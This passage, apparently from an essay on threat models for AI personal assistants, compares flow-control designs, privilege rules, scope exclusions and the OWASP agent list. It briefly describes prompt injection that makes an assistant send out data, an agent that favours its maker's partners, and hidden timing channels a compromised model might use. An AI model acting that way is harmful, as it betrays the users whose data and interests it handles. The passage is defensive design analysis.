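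Wei and Xiong prove that outside text cannot add to the allowed effects under these conditions, but they have not tested the design in a deployed system. The hard part is making sure each service declares everything a call might do, including passing data to another company.

David C recommends a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading an email from a stranger could not open the user's private chats. This would prevent many attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking Mike's messages to answer a restaurant's question about allergies.

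### What should the model leave out?

Some harms are beyond the control of any agent design. *Agent libOS* (2026) does not claim to stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data, and *Approve What, Exactly?* excludes people who knowingly approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. Forough and colleagues also exclude attacks that only make a service unavailable. These exclusions are sensible for a threat model about privacy and authority, but the threat model for an assistant that handles urgent medical messages would need to cover availability.

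The designer can also leave a compromised phone out of scope, as long as they make clear that the other guarantees largely fail if the phone is compromised. Trade secrets belong in the companies' own threat models. Wei and Xiong leave out hidden channels that a compromised model might use, such as the timing of its actions. A designer can accept that limit for an agent that books restaurants, but perhaps not for one that handles a journalist's confidential sources.

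The threat model should include prompt injection, ordinary mistakes and other people's data. An assistant faces all of them in normal use, and leaving them out would make its guarantees look much stronger than they are.

### Does such a long list help designers?

A designer preparing a product for release can fairly object that ten adversaries are too many to address at once. OWASP (2025), an organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, offers a shorter alternative in its top ten for agents. The list draws on actual incidents and begins with attacks that hijack an agent's goal, such as hidden prompts that make an assistant send out data. It is a good place to start, but a list based on incidents covers only problems that someone has noticed. An agent that slightly favours its maker's partners, or reveals one unnecessary fact in each search, may never cause a reported incident.

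The table is long partly because it lists adversaries rather than tasks for the designer. Flow rules enforced outside the model help against strangers, people asking for information, service operators and simple mistakes, so they deserve priority over a defence against only one of these. The order of work also depends on the assistant's authority. An assistant that can only read needs a secure cloud model and no hidden ways to send data. It also needs reliable approval screens before it can send messages, and flow rules, spending limits and quick revocation before it can act alone.

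This ordering does not settle what to do about the maker and the state. A company's designers can publish their software and let users choose flow rules from another supplier, but they can hardly protect users from the company itself or refuse a lawful order on its behalf. Customers, independent researchers and legislators have to address those two threats.
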